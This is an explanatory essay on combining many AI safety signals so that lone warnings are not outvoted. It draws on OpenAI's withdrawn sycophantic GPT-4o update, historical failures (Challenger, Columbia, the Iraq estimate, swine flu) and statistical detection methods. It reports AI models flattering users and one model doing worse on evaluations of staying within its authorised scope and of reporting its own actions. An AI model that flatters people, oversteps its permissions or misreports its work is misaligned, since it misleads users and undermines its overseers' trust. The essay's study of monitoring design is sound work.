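# Keeping minority warnings alive in AI risk monitoring

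## How many safety signals become one verdict

An AI developer must decide, before each release and many times a day afterwards, whether its system is safe enough. These decisions include whether to ship an update, block a reply or refer a conversation to a human reviewer. No single measurement can settle them, so developers combine many partial judgments into a verdict, the overall judgment they act on.

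A source is anything that gives a safety judgment, and some sources are automatic. A safety classifier is a model that labels prompts or outputs as harmful or harmless. An AI judge is a general language model that a developer uses to assess another model's output. Developers can run both on huge numbers of conversations. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy (flattery, or agreement for the sake of approval) in conversations where people sought personal guidance. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to a passage that the software developer Willison (2026) quoted on a blog. So even a single source's result may be an average that hides much higher rates on some topics.

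Other sources are people who have handled the system. Testers try it before release, and some of them do red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model fail in order to find faults before they cause harm. Employees notice things as they work, and users report incidents. Forecasters instead estimate the probability of future events, such as a serious cyberattack carried out with a model's help within the next year. It may be a long time before anyone knows whether they were right.

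### The common aggregation rules

An aggregation rule is a procedure for turning many sources' judgments into one. Suppose five sources rate the same update from 0 (no concern) to 10 (severe concern). The developer weights each rating by how much it trusts the source, and holds back any update whose combined score reaches 5.

| Source | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 1 | 0.30 |
| Classifier B | 2 | 0.30 |
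| AI judge | 1 | 0.20 |
| Forecaster | 3 | 0.10 |
| Expert tester | 9 | 0.10 |

Four common rules give these results:

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (a score of 5 or more is a vote to hold) | 1 of 5 votes to hold | Release |
| Weighted mean (each score times its weight, added up) | 2.3 | Release |
| Median (the middle score) | 2 | Release |
| Maximum (the highest score) | 9 | Hold |

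The tester's 9 is a minority signal, a warning from few or low-weighted sources that the aggregation rule would override. Majority vote counts a 9 no more than a 5. The median would be 2 whether the tester said 3 or 10. The weighted mean changes only slightly with the tester's score. Raising the 9 to a 10 would lift it from 2.3 to 2.4, so this tester cannot stop a release alone, even with a 10.

Taking the maximum can produce many false alarms, because sources sometimes flag harmless updates. They also make the opposite mistake, a miss, when they fail to flag a harmful one. Suppose each of five sources is wrong 20% of the time, whether the update is harmful or harmless, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is then wrong only about 6% of the time, because at least three sources must err on the same update. Under the maximum rule, one mistaken flag is enough, so about 67% of harmless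 updates raise a false alarm.

How much work those percentages create depends on the base rate, which is how common the harmful thing is among everything examined. If 10 of 1,000 updates are harmful, majority vote catches nine of them on average and wrongly stops about 57 harmless ones. The maximum rule catches practically all ten but wrongly stops about 666. No developer could work that way for long, and a single broken classifier stuck at a score of 10 would stop every update. A good argument for aggregating signals is that independent errors cancel and one faulty source does not decide the outcome.

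The sources need to be independent because errors from a shared blind spot do not cancel. Each further source with the same blind spot adds confidence without adding accuracy. Something similar happened at OpenAI in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT‑4o update that flattered people. GPT‑4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement of 29 April. In it, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said little about how the update had passed its release checks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published three days later, went through the release process check by check.

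The problem began in training, which also combines several signals. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The relative weights of those signals affect how the model behaves. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and made other changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

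The finished candidate then went through several kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations ran it on fixed datasets covering mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness.
- Internal experts spent a good deal of time talking to it, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI also had evaluations for hallucination and deception, which it used more to track progress than to block anything.
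- A small A/B test gave the new version to some users and compared their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns with those for the old one.

For frontier models or risky new products, the process also includes red-teaming and tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with bioweapons. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) estimates that the whole process produces hundreds of separate signals before a release.

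Nearly all the signals that OpenAI describes were good. The offline evaluations generally looked fine, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold an update with positive evaluations and A/B results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

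By OpenAI's account, the people who made that decision had only a vague warning. The company says that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged it in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that the candidate (known internally as HH) was too eager to validate the user. Three employees said that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. The two accounts may both be true, since colleagues can discuss a complaint without recording it in the test results as a named fault. But if the employees are right, the warning was more specific than the company's version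 suggests, and some of its content was lost before the decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention one who asked mockingly about a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. To limit the damage, that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

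Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest miss was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks, which had given a correct warning. Lambert is more forgiving, noting that odd-feeling models are common, that it is hard to pin down what is wrong with them, and that engineers learn to trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. Both readings are fair, but neither addresses how little the many favourable results showed about sycophancy. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, so good scores on the other tests were no evidence that the fault was absent. The A/B test was worse than uninformative, because people often like flattery and a more flattering model therefore tends to score better. Thumbs ratings were also used both to train the update and to evaluate it.

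OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call" and changed its rules, promising to block launches over behaviour problems with deception, unreliability or personality. It also promised to block launches because of qualitative signals, even when A/B results look good.

A later case tests only part of that promise. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns raised by its own researchers, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Behaviour did block this launch, but the researchers' concerns were also consistent with the evaluation results. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope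 and one on reporting what it had done. A case in which the researchers' concerns and the evaluation results disagreed, as they did in April 2025, would be a harder test.

### Verdict and trigger

OpenAI framed its choice in 2025 as launching or withholding, but it could also have investigated the testers' concerns before deciding. The commentary *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, written that May, argues that if the testers say something is off, the company must at minimum find out why, and may then decide to launch anyway. It also proposes giving the testers a collective veto, which would block a launch until somebody persuaded them. This is a separate proposal, and it would do far more harm when the testers are wrong. OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of earlier updates that also felt off but turned out fine, so nobody outside the company can say how often a veto would have stopped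 a good release.

Finding out why needs much less certainty than withholding does, and a little arithmetic shows how much less. Let *p* be the chance that a warning is right, *H* the harm that a release would do if it is, *D* the cost of delay, and *C* the cost of a check that finds a real fault with probability *d*. Compared with simply releasing, holding back on the warning alone pays when

*p* × *H* > *D*.

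Checking first, and holding back only if the check finds the fault, pays when

*p* × *d* × (*H* − *D*) > *C*.

If *H* is 100, *D* is 20, *C* is 1 and *d* is one half, holding back a release is justified only when a warning has more than a 20% chance of being right, while a check is justified above 2.5%. One source from the earlier example is wrong 20% of the time. If 10 in 1,000 updates are harmful, it flags eight of the harmful ones and 198 of the harmless ones, so about 4% of its flags are right. A flag from this source is therefore much too weak to stop a release but strong enough to justify a check, provided that the sources that raised no flag were not looking for the same fault.

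A signal too weak to change the verdict may still justify a check. Developers can provide for this with a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that starts a check or closer monitoring without settling the verdict. In the example with five scores, the developer could keep the median for the verdict and add a trigger for any single score of 8 or more. The median is still 2, which favours release, but because the tester gave a 9, somebody must find out what the tester saw. If the check finds something, the sources score the update again with the new evidence. If it finds nothing, the developer has run one check on a false alarm. Fixing the condition beforehand matters because a team with a launch date and a page of good results will usually find a reason to put off checking a particular doubt.

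A trigger also needs a check that it can start, and OpenAI had none ready in April 2025. Steven Adler, who had led the company's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) that OpenAI "hadn't run the right tests". Such tests were feasible. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's own Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, also discouraged sycophancy. It is less certain that a test would have caught this instance, a doubt Adler also raises. The *d* in the formula stands for the chance that a test catches the fault, so a poor test makes checking less valuable.

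Some warnings remain unresolved after the check, because it finds nothing clear or because the harm would take weeks of use to appear. These can become watch items, which are recorded minority signals with an owner, an indicator to follow, a threshold and a review date. For "feels slightly off", the owner might be a member of the Model Behavior team, who would track what share of the bad ideas in a fixed set the model praises. The threshold might be twice the previous version's share, and the review might take place one week after launch.

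The record would have been useful even after the rollback. OpenAI returned to a late-March version, known internally as GG. By then its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. If the owner had set a threshold against GG, an already flattering model would have counted as normal, so the owner would have had to compare both versions with an older one.

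## Where earlier warnings were lost

Nobody outside OpenAI can compare its account of April 2025 with the messages its staff exchanged. Some older failures are easier to study because official inquiries questioned the people involved and published their memos, charts and e-mails. With these records, a reader can follow a warning from the person who raised it to the point where it stopped having any effect.

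### Challenger, 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built the boosters in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. Cold stiffens the rubber, so the ring takes longer to fill the gap. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared using a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

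Six months earlier, Boisjoly had warned in a memo reproduced by the Online Ethics Center that unless Thiokol made the joint its top priority, "we stand in jeopardy of losing a flight". On 27 January, the forecast for the next morning's launch was 26°F, which alarmed Thiokol's engineers enough that they asked for a teleconference with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later reconstructed the call from testimony.

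The warning began as Thiokol's official position. Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. George Hardy of Marshall replied that he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might keep the shuttle from flying until April.

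Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. About ten engineers and four managers were in the room. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they could see that nobody was listening, and by Boisjoly's account no engineer spoke in favour. Jerald Mason, the senior manager, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The engineers became a minority only because the four managers decided among themselves, without counting them. Thiokol then came back on the line and recommended launch.

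They had also presented their case badly. When people on the call asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he could not. Somebody pointed out that gas had leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F as well, which seemed to rule out temperature as the cause. But the managers were comparing only the flights that had O-ring damage, and those were scattered between 53°F and 75°F. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident added the undamaged flights:

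| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance of the seven damaged flights including all four of the coldest would be about 1 in 300. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission could see the results when it chose where to divide the flights. Still, the records existed that night, and drawing up the table would not have taken long.

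The engineers spent the evening trying to prove that the seal would fail, although a readiness review normally requires the contractor to show that its hardware is safe. Lund testified that he realised only days afterwards that this requirement had been reversed. The engineers could not have met the new standard even with perfect knowledge. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that five of the seals held on the day of the accident, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

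Four senior officials who could have stopped the launch, including the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, and the launch director, testified that they had known nothing of Thiokol's objection. Mulloy spoke to Aldrich by phone at about 11:30 that night about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings because he thought his own level had resolved the issue. Marshall's director, William Lucas, had learned at about seven that evening, before the main call, that Thiokol was worried about the seals. At five the next morning he heard that the matter had been resolved and that everyone now agreed.

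NASA also had something close to a watch item for the O-rings. In July 1985 it placed a formal constraint on launches because of O-ring damage, but Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem, although its own task force was still looking for a solution. Brian Russell, who drafted the request, told the commission he did it "because I was asked to". Marshall's engineering director wanted old problems off the list. Staff logged the request on 18 December and marked the problem closed on 23 January, five days before the launch. Mulloy called the closure an error and said it explained why the O-rings did not come up as an open constraint at the readiness review. It is at best a partial explanation, because the top-level review took place on 15 January, when the log contained only the request.

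The managers had evidence for their view. In tests, O-rings with large pieces cut out of them had still sealed, and two rings had worked at 30°F, though not in a real joint. The 53°F limit was also hard to defend. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, argued for delay that night, but he said he could see why NASA objected to 53°F. He understood that the motor was supposedly qualified only down to 40°F, and he could not see why NASA would accept anything lower. In an earlier call that day, Thiokol had suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon. A few hours' delay would have done little harm, so even a fairly small chance that the engineers were right would have justified it.

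### Columbia, 2003

Seventeen years later, a group of NASA engineers and contractors asked only for a photograph. The shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. The next day, film analysts saw that a large piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank and hit the left wing, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in *Decision-making during the flight*, counted three separate requests for military pictures of the wing in orbit:

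- On the second day of the flight, Bob Page, who chaired the film analysts' group, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the Kennedy Space Center.
- On the sixth day, Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, telephoned Lambert Austin, a manager at the Johnson Space Center.
- That afternoon Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the Debris Assessment Team, e-mailed an engineering manager: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

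Hale and Austin both contacted the Defense Department about getting pictures of the shuttle, and it began planning. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, then asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and they all said no. She never asked the Debris Assessment Team, which was analysing the strike. NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it. Rocha had sent his own request through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, so shuttle managers treated it as something engineers would like to have.

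The team took the cancellation as an answer to its own request. A contractor's manager told Rocha's co-chair that NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need", a phrase that most of the team could not explain to investigators. The engineers had to show that the damage was bad before they could get the pictures they needed to assess it. Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague, but did not send it because he did not want to jump the chain of command.

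Meanwhile the team estimated the damage with a program called Crater. Engineers had tested Crater on debris of about three cubic inches, but the foam was roughly 400 times larger. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the heat-resistant tile. The team discounted this, partly because Crater had overestimated damage from small pieces. On 24 January the team told Don McCormack, a mission manager, that its analysis showed no threat to the flight, but stressed how uncertain the analysis was. An hour later McCormack summarised the briefing for Ham's team without the charts, though he mentioned "a lot of uncertainty". Ham restated the result as meaning that tiles would need replacing after landing, and the official minutes left out the debris strike. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven crew members.

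On 27 January, when a manager asked Rocha and several other engineers directly, they all agreed that the flight was safe, but they still wanted the pictures. They were warning that nobody knew the condition of the wing, so managers did not ignore a prediction of disaster. That warning doesn't fit a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", but it does fit a trigger, because nobody has to claim first that the vehicle is in danger.

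Ham's reason for not checking was that nobody could do anything about the damage anyway. If she was right, a photograph would have been useless, since a check helps only when somebody can act on what it finds. But nobody had studied what could be done. After the accident, NASA did so at the board's request and judged that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been difficult but feasible if managers had learned of the damage early in the flight.

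### The Iraq estimate, 2002

In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, the US intelligence agencies produced a National Intelligence Estimate on its weapons programmes, a document that gives their joint judgment and records disagreements. Much of the nuclear case rested on aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Technical experts at the Energy Department thought the tubes were poorly suited to that use. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) accepted the experts' view and thought the tubes were much more likely to be for artillery rockets.

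The agencies recorded these dissents, as *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) shows, but gave them less prominence than the majority view. The main text called the tubes and some related purchases "compelling evidence" of a revived enrichment effort. Energy's disagreement followed in a one-sentence parenthesis. INR's dissent took up two paragraphs at the end, which the opening paragraph mentioned. The agencies reported on page 24 that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, but INR's opinion that these claims were "highly dubious" appeared in an annex on page 84.

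The way the agencies counted opinions also hid how weak the evidence was. Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but agreed that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme, so it sided with the majority on the overall conclusion, leaving INR's as the only alternative view. Yet INR considered the tubes central to the argument for that conclusion. A reader who knew only how many agencies accepted the conclusion would not have learned that some of the government's best-qualified specialists disputed its main technical support.

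The disagreement over the tubes reached President George W. Bush. A summary prepared for him reported that INR and Energy's intelligence branch thought the tubes were more likely meant for conventional weapons, according to Mother Jones' *Bush told repeatedly that aluminum tubes were not for building a nuclear weapon*. Three months later he still cited the tubes in his State of the Union address, which a better reporting channel would not have prevented.

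The public was told much less about the disagreement. *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, the version the CIA published that October, said that most intelligence specialists thought the tubes were for centrifuges, while "some" believed they were for conventional weapons. It did not identify the "some" or give their reasons, so readers could not tell that they included the Energy Department's experts. It also left out a dissent by the Air Force's intelligence director, who doubted that Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological weapons. In early September, officials had spoken as if nobody disagreed about the tubes, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS, 2003), a nuclear research group. The White House released the dissents in July 2003, after the invasion. The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements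 of the NIE Document* reprinted the released text and marked the words missing from the public version.

American-led inspectors later found that Iraq had not revived its nuclear programme and that the tubes were most likely for rockets. INR was in the minority because it doubted the majority's alarm, so a procedure that protected only warnings of danger would not have protected its dissent.

### Swine flu, 1976

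Early in 1976, a new influenza virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Doctors confirmed 13 cases, one of them fatal, and blood tests suggested that up to 230 soldiers had caught it. The virus resembled one that scientists linked to the 1918 pandemic. Nobody found it spreading outside the base, so the signal was weak, but the possible harm was enormous. David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole country, and President Gerald Ford announced the plan on 24 March.

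Vaccinations began on 1 October, but the expected pandemic never came. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by 16 December, when the government suspended the programme because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. In their 1979 study, *Guillain-Barré Syndrome Following Vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program*, Lawrence Schonberger and colleagues counted 1,098 cases from October to January. Of these patients, 532 had received the vaccine before they fell ill. Some would have become ill anyway, and the researchers put the added risk at slightly under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or around 400 extra cases.

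The government's new health secretary asked the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg to find out what had gone wrong. One of their main criticisms in *The Swine Flu Affair*, published in 1978, was that the government had decided more in March than it needed to. They did not blame officials for taking the virus seriously. Manufacturers had to start in March to have vaccine by the autumn, but the government could decide later whether to inject it. It could have ordered the vaccine, stored it and watched for the virus during the Southern Hemisphere's winter, which passed without an outbreak.

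Officials had an argument against stockpiling the vaccine. Influenza can cross a country in weeks, and a vaccine takes about two weeks to protect anyone, so a campaign that waited for the first outbreak might have come too late. That risk was real, though it is easier to dismiss in hindsight. But it doesn't explain why officials had not prepared to reconsider, another failing that Neustadt and Fineberg identified. Russell Alexander, a member of the government's vaccine advisory committee, had wanted to know what new evidence should make them change course. Nobody settled on an answer, and officials did not make a fresh decision even after months without a new outbreak as a result.

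### What such cases can prove

Accounts of disasters make the warnings look clearer than they were. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter explained why in *Pearl Harbor*, her 1962 study of the 1941 Japanese attack. American codebreakers had intercepted much relevant material, including a request from Tokyo for the positions of ships in the harbour. She called such clues signals, and the irrelevant or misleading material around them noise. Tokyo was asking about ships in other ports too, and other evidence pointed to attacks elsewhere. "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," she wrote. An inquiry that traces one signal back from the disaster leaves out most of the noise. Mulloy made a similar point in his defence, testifying that his level handled many problems that never went up to Aldrich.

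The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured part of this effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In one experiment, people read a short account of a little-known war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. Fischhoff told one group nothing about the result and told each of four other groups that a different outcome had happened. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account. Readers who were not told the result gave a British victory about 34% on average, and those told the British had won gave it 57%. The figures for a Gurkha victory were 21% and 38%. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still gave the reported outcome too high a probability.

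Hindsight bias weakens some of the evidence about Challenger. The commission concluded that the launch would very probably not have gone ahead if the decision-makers had known all the facts, and several officials testified that they would have objected. But they testified after seven people had died, and Fischhoff's subjects could not set aside even the outcome of a war they had never heard of. Documents written beforehand are much better evidence. Boisjoly's memo, Rocha's e-mails and INR's paragraphs show what their writers thought at the time and why. INR's reasons for doubting the tubes included the very large quantities, the way Iraq had tested them and how little it did to hide the purchases. A reader in 2002 could have judged those reasons without knowing the outcome.

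Even with the best documents, inquiries are limited because they usually start from disasters. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 projects end in disaster, and that somebody had warned in writing in nine of those 10. An investigator would conclude that warnings nearly always come before disasters. But whether managers should act on warnings depends on the other 990 projects, which nobody investigates. If 2% of those had similar warnings, about 31% of all the warnings were right. If 30% had them, only about 3% were right, yet a study of the 10 disasters would find the same thing in both cases.

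The swine flu programme shows that warnings can be wrong, but adding it to three famous failures does not make a fair sample. A fair sample would include every warning of a given kind from a defined set of decisions, such as every recommendation against a shuttle launch, including those before uneventful flights. Researchers would have to define in advance what counts as a warning, have people who did not know the outcomes rate how serious each warning was, and measure the losses from every delay. This depends on organisations keeping the signals they reject, as NASA kept the low Antarctic ozone readings that its software had flagged as suspect.

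Even then, some warnings would be hard to score. Seven shuttle flights had come back with damaged O-rings before Challenger, and foam had come off the same part of the fuel tank on at least six flights before Columbia's last. Those safe returns reassured managers. But if a damaged O-ring had carried a 5% chance of destroying the shuttle, there would still have been about a 70% chance that all seven flights returned safely. Counting a warning as a false alarm whenever the shuttle returned safely would have repeated the managers' mistake. Warnings that people acted on are no easier to score, because when a postponed launch later goes well, the delay may have prevented an accident or may have been unnecessary. A check can sometimes show whether a warning was right, as a photograph of Columbia's wing might have done.

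The political scientist Richard Betts doubted that reforms could solve the problem. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argued that intelligence failures come more often from leaders who discount warnings than from analysts who fail to provide them, and that every standard remedy has drawbacks. A more sensitive warning system misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, and people who have heard several false alarms stop responding. Israel partly mobilised in the spring of 1973 for an attack that did not come, and its leaders discounted similar signs before the attack that October. Betts also expected an official devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against the prevailing view, to become a ritual that leaders could ignore. This is a fair objection to the formal dissent procedures that NASA and the intelligence agencies have since adopted.

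The Iraq estimate fits his argument. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had hidden much more than analysts had thought, and the 2002 estimate cited those discoveries as a reason to believe that analysts were again seeing only part of what Iraq was doing. After missing a real programme, analysts lowered their standard of evidence and reported one that did not exist.

Betts's objection is strongest against reforms that make a warning more likely to decide the outcome. It is weaker against a small check, because a false alarm then leads to a photograph or a few hours of work rather than a mobilisation, though staff can tire of needless checks too. The four cases show where people lost a lone warning or could have taken a smaller step first, but they cannot show how often such warnings are right. The table leaves out swine flu because officials heard that warning and acted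 on it.

| Loss point | Challenger | Columbia | Iraq estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not asked | Thiokol's managers left the engineers out of the final decision | Ham did not ask the team analysing the strike whether it wanted pictures | The agencies did ask, and recorded the dissents |
| Softened in summary | Marshall's director heard that the concern had been resolved | The minutes left out the debris strike | The public version reduced two departments' dissent to "some" |
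| Burden of proof reversed | Engineers had to prove that the seal would fail | Engineers had to show a "mandatory need" for pictures | INR kept the burden on those claiming a revived programme, but the majority did not adopt its view |
| No one able to act | Engineers could not stop the launch, and the officials who could did not know of their objection | The team could not order pictures itself | The president knew about the dispute over the tubes and could have acted |

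## Deciding when a lone signal deserves a check

In the example with five sources, a single score of 8 or more triggered a check. That threshold was arbitrary, and it would work badly with 500 sources, because more sources produce more high scores by chance. To set a sensible threshold, a developer needs to know how often noise alone would produce a score that high, and how the resources a check takes compare with the loss it might prevent.

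### Adding scores up or taking the highest

To compare sources that use different scales, statisticians convert each reading to a z-score, which is how many standard deviations the reading is above that source's average when nothing is wrong. If the readings taken when nothing is wrong follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve, about 2% of them will have a z-score above 2, and about one in 32,000 will have a z-score above 4.

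Suppose that 100 independent sources assess the same update, and one gives a z-score of 4 while the rest stay near 0. The standard way to combine z-scores, Stouffer's method, is to add them up and divide by the square root of their number. Here that gives 4/10, or 0.4. Noise alone produces a combined score at least that high about 34% of the time, so it is no reason to worry. The highest score is much more surprising. The chance that at least one of 100 harmless readings reaches 4 is

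1 − (1 − 0.0000317)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.3%.

Now suppose that every source gives 0.4. The combined score is 40/10, or 4. Noise produces a score that high once in 32,000 times, but no single reading would stand out. In practice the readings would scatter around 0.4 and the highest would be about 2.9, still unremarkable among 100 sources.

| Readings | Combined score | Chance of this from noise | Highest score | Chance of this from noise |
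|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 4, the rest near 0 | 0.4 | 34% | 4 | 0.3% |
| All scattered around 0.4 | about 4 | 0.003% | about 2.9 | 17% |

Adding up all the scores dilutes a single high one, while taking the maximum of 100 scores discards the other 99. A developer can run both tests on the same data. This roughly doubles the false alarms, but making each test slightly stricter brings them back down.

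The maximum test's threshold must rise with the number of sources, but only slowly. To keep false alarms at 5%, it should be about 1.6 for one source, 3.3 for 100 and 5.3 for a million. The threshold must also account for repeated readings. If 100 sources report every day, noise will push one of them to 4 about once a year.

A score of 4 suggests that something other than ordinary noise produced the reading, but the cause may lie in the source, such as a change to the classifier's software the day before. So it is often best to start with the easiest check, which is to run the source again or ask the tester to repeat the test.

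### A few faint warnings

Sometimes five sources out of 100 each pick up a faint sign of the same fault. None of the five scores stands out, and five are too few to move the total much. Donoho and Jin studied this problem in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004). One of their motivating examples was detecting a biological attack early, when a few districts report slightly more of some symptom than usual and nobody knows in advance which districts will.

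They started from a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would give 12.5. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results is itself surprising. For any significance level *α*, let *F* be the share of the *n* sources whose p-value (the chance that noise would give a reading at least that high) is *α* or less. The score is then

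√*n* × (*F* − *α*) / √(*α*(1 − *α*)).

The psychologist's score is −0.43, and Tukey suggested treating a score of 2 or more as meaningful. Donoho and Jin calculate the score at every significance level up to some limit, such as one half, and call the highest the higher criticism statistic. This way, nobody has to guess beforehand whether the evidence lies in two extreme readings or 20 mild ones.

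To find out how faint a warning can be before no test will detect it, they used a sparse-mixture model. Most sources give pure noise, with an average z-score of 0. A small fraction *ε* have noticed something, and their scores average *μ*. Both quantities depend on the number of sources:

*ε* = *n*^(−*β*) and *μ* = √(2*r* log *n*).

A larger *β* means that fewer sources have noticed, and a larger *r* means that each of them gives a stronger signal. With a great many sources, reliable detection is possible if

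- *r* > *β* − 1/2, when *β* is between 1/2 and 3/4;
- *r* > (1 − √(1 − *β*))², when *β* is between 3/4 and 1.

This limit is called the detection boundary. The rarer the affected sources are, the stronger each one's signal has to be, and below the boundary every test fails. According to *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021), Ingster derived the boundary first and Jin later derived it independently. Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism works everywhere above it without needing the values of *β* or *r*. The maximum does equally well when *β* is 3/4 or more, but needs a stronger signal when *β* is below 3/4. Fisher's method, an older test that adds up the logarithms of the p-values, fails throughout this range because too few sources are affected to shift the total.

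The values of *β* give a rough guide for *n* sources. If more than about √*n* of them have noticed something, adding up the scores can reveal it. If fewer than about the fourth root of *n* have noticed it, the highest score is as good a test as any. Higher criticism has the advantage between these two limits, which are 10 and about three for 100 sources.

The advantage is often small. These are the average z-scores that the affected sources need, according to the formulas, when there are a million sources:

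| Affected sources | Higher criticism | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The formulas describe the limit as the number of sources grows indefinitely, so they are approximate even for a million sources. Donoho and Jin warned that the number of sources needed can become enormous close to the boundary, and they left open whether their motivating examples were realistic. No developer has a million testers, but one might have a million classifier scores from a day's conversations.

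The method can do well in that setting. The review *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) includes a simulation with a million scores, 1,000 of them with an average of 2. Over 100 repetitions, the higher criticism values with and without the signal were well separated. The clearest evidence is well above the average score of the affected sources. Noise alone puts about 22,750 scores above 2, and the signal adds about 480, or 3.2 standard deviations of the noise count. Only about 32 noise scores exceed 4, and the signal adds about 23, or 4 standard deviations. Stouffer's method would give a combined score of only about 2 here, and the maximum score would pass a 5% threshold less than half the time.

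Higher criticism is less suitable for the lone warning. For one source at 4 among 100, the statistic is 17.7, far above Tukey's suggested threshold of 2. But the smallest p-value makes the statistic erratic, and noise alone pushes it above a large value *t* with a probability of about 1/*t*². For 17.7 this is again 0.3%, so the calculation adds nothing to the maximum test. To avoid this erratic behavior, Donoho and Jin often recommend a modified version that skips p-values below 1/*n*. With 100 sources, that version would skip the lone 4, whose p-value is about 0.00003. A developer who used it to protect minority signals would therefore miss lone warnings like the tester's in the five-source example.

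Higher criticism also has a practical drawback. Near the boundary, it can show that some sources have noticed something without identifying which ones. A high maximum identifies the source it came from, so it is clear whom to ask.

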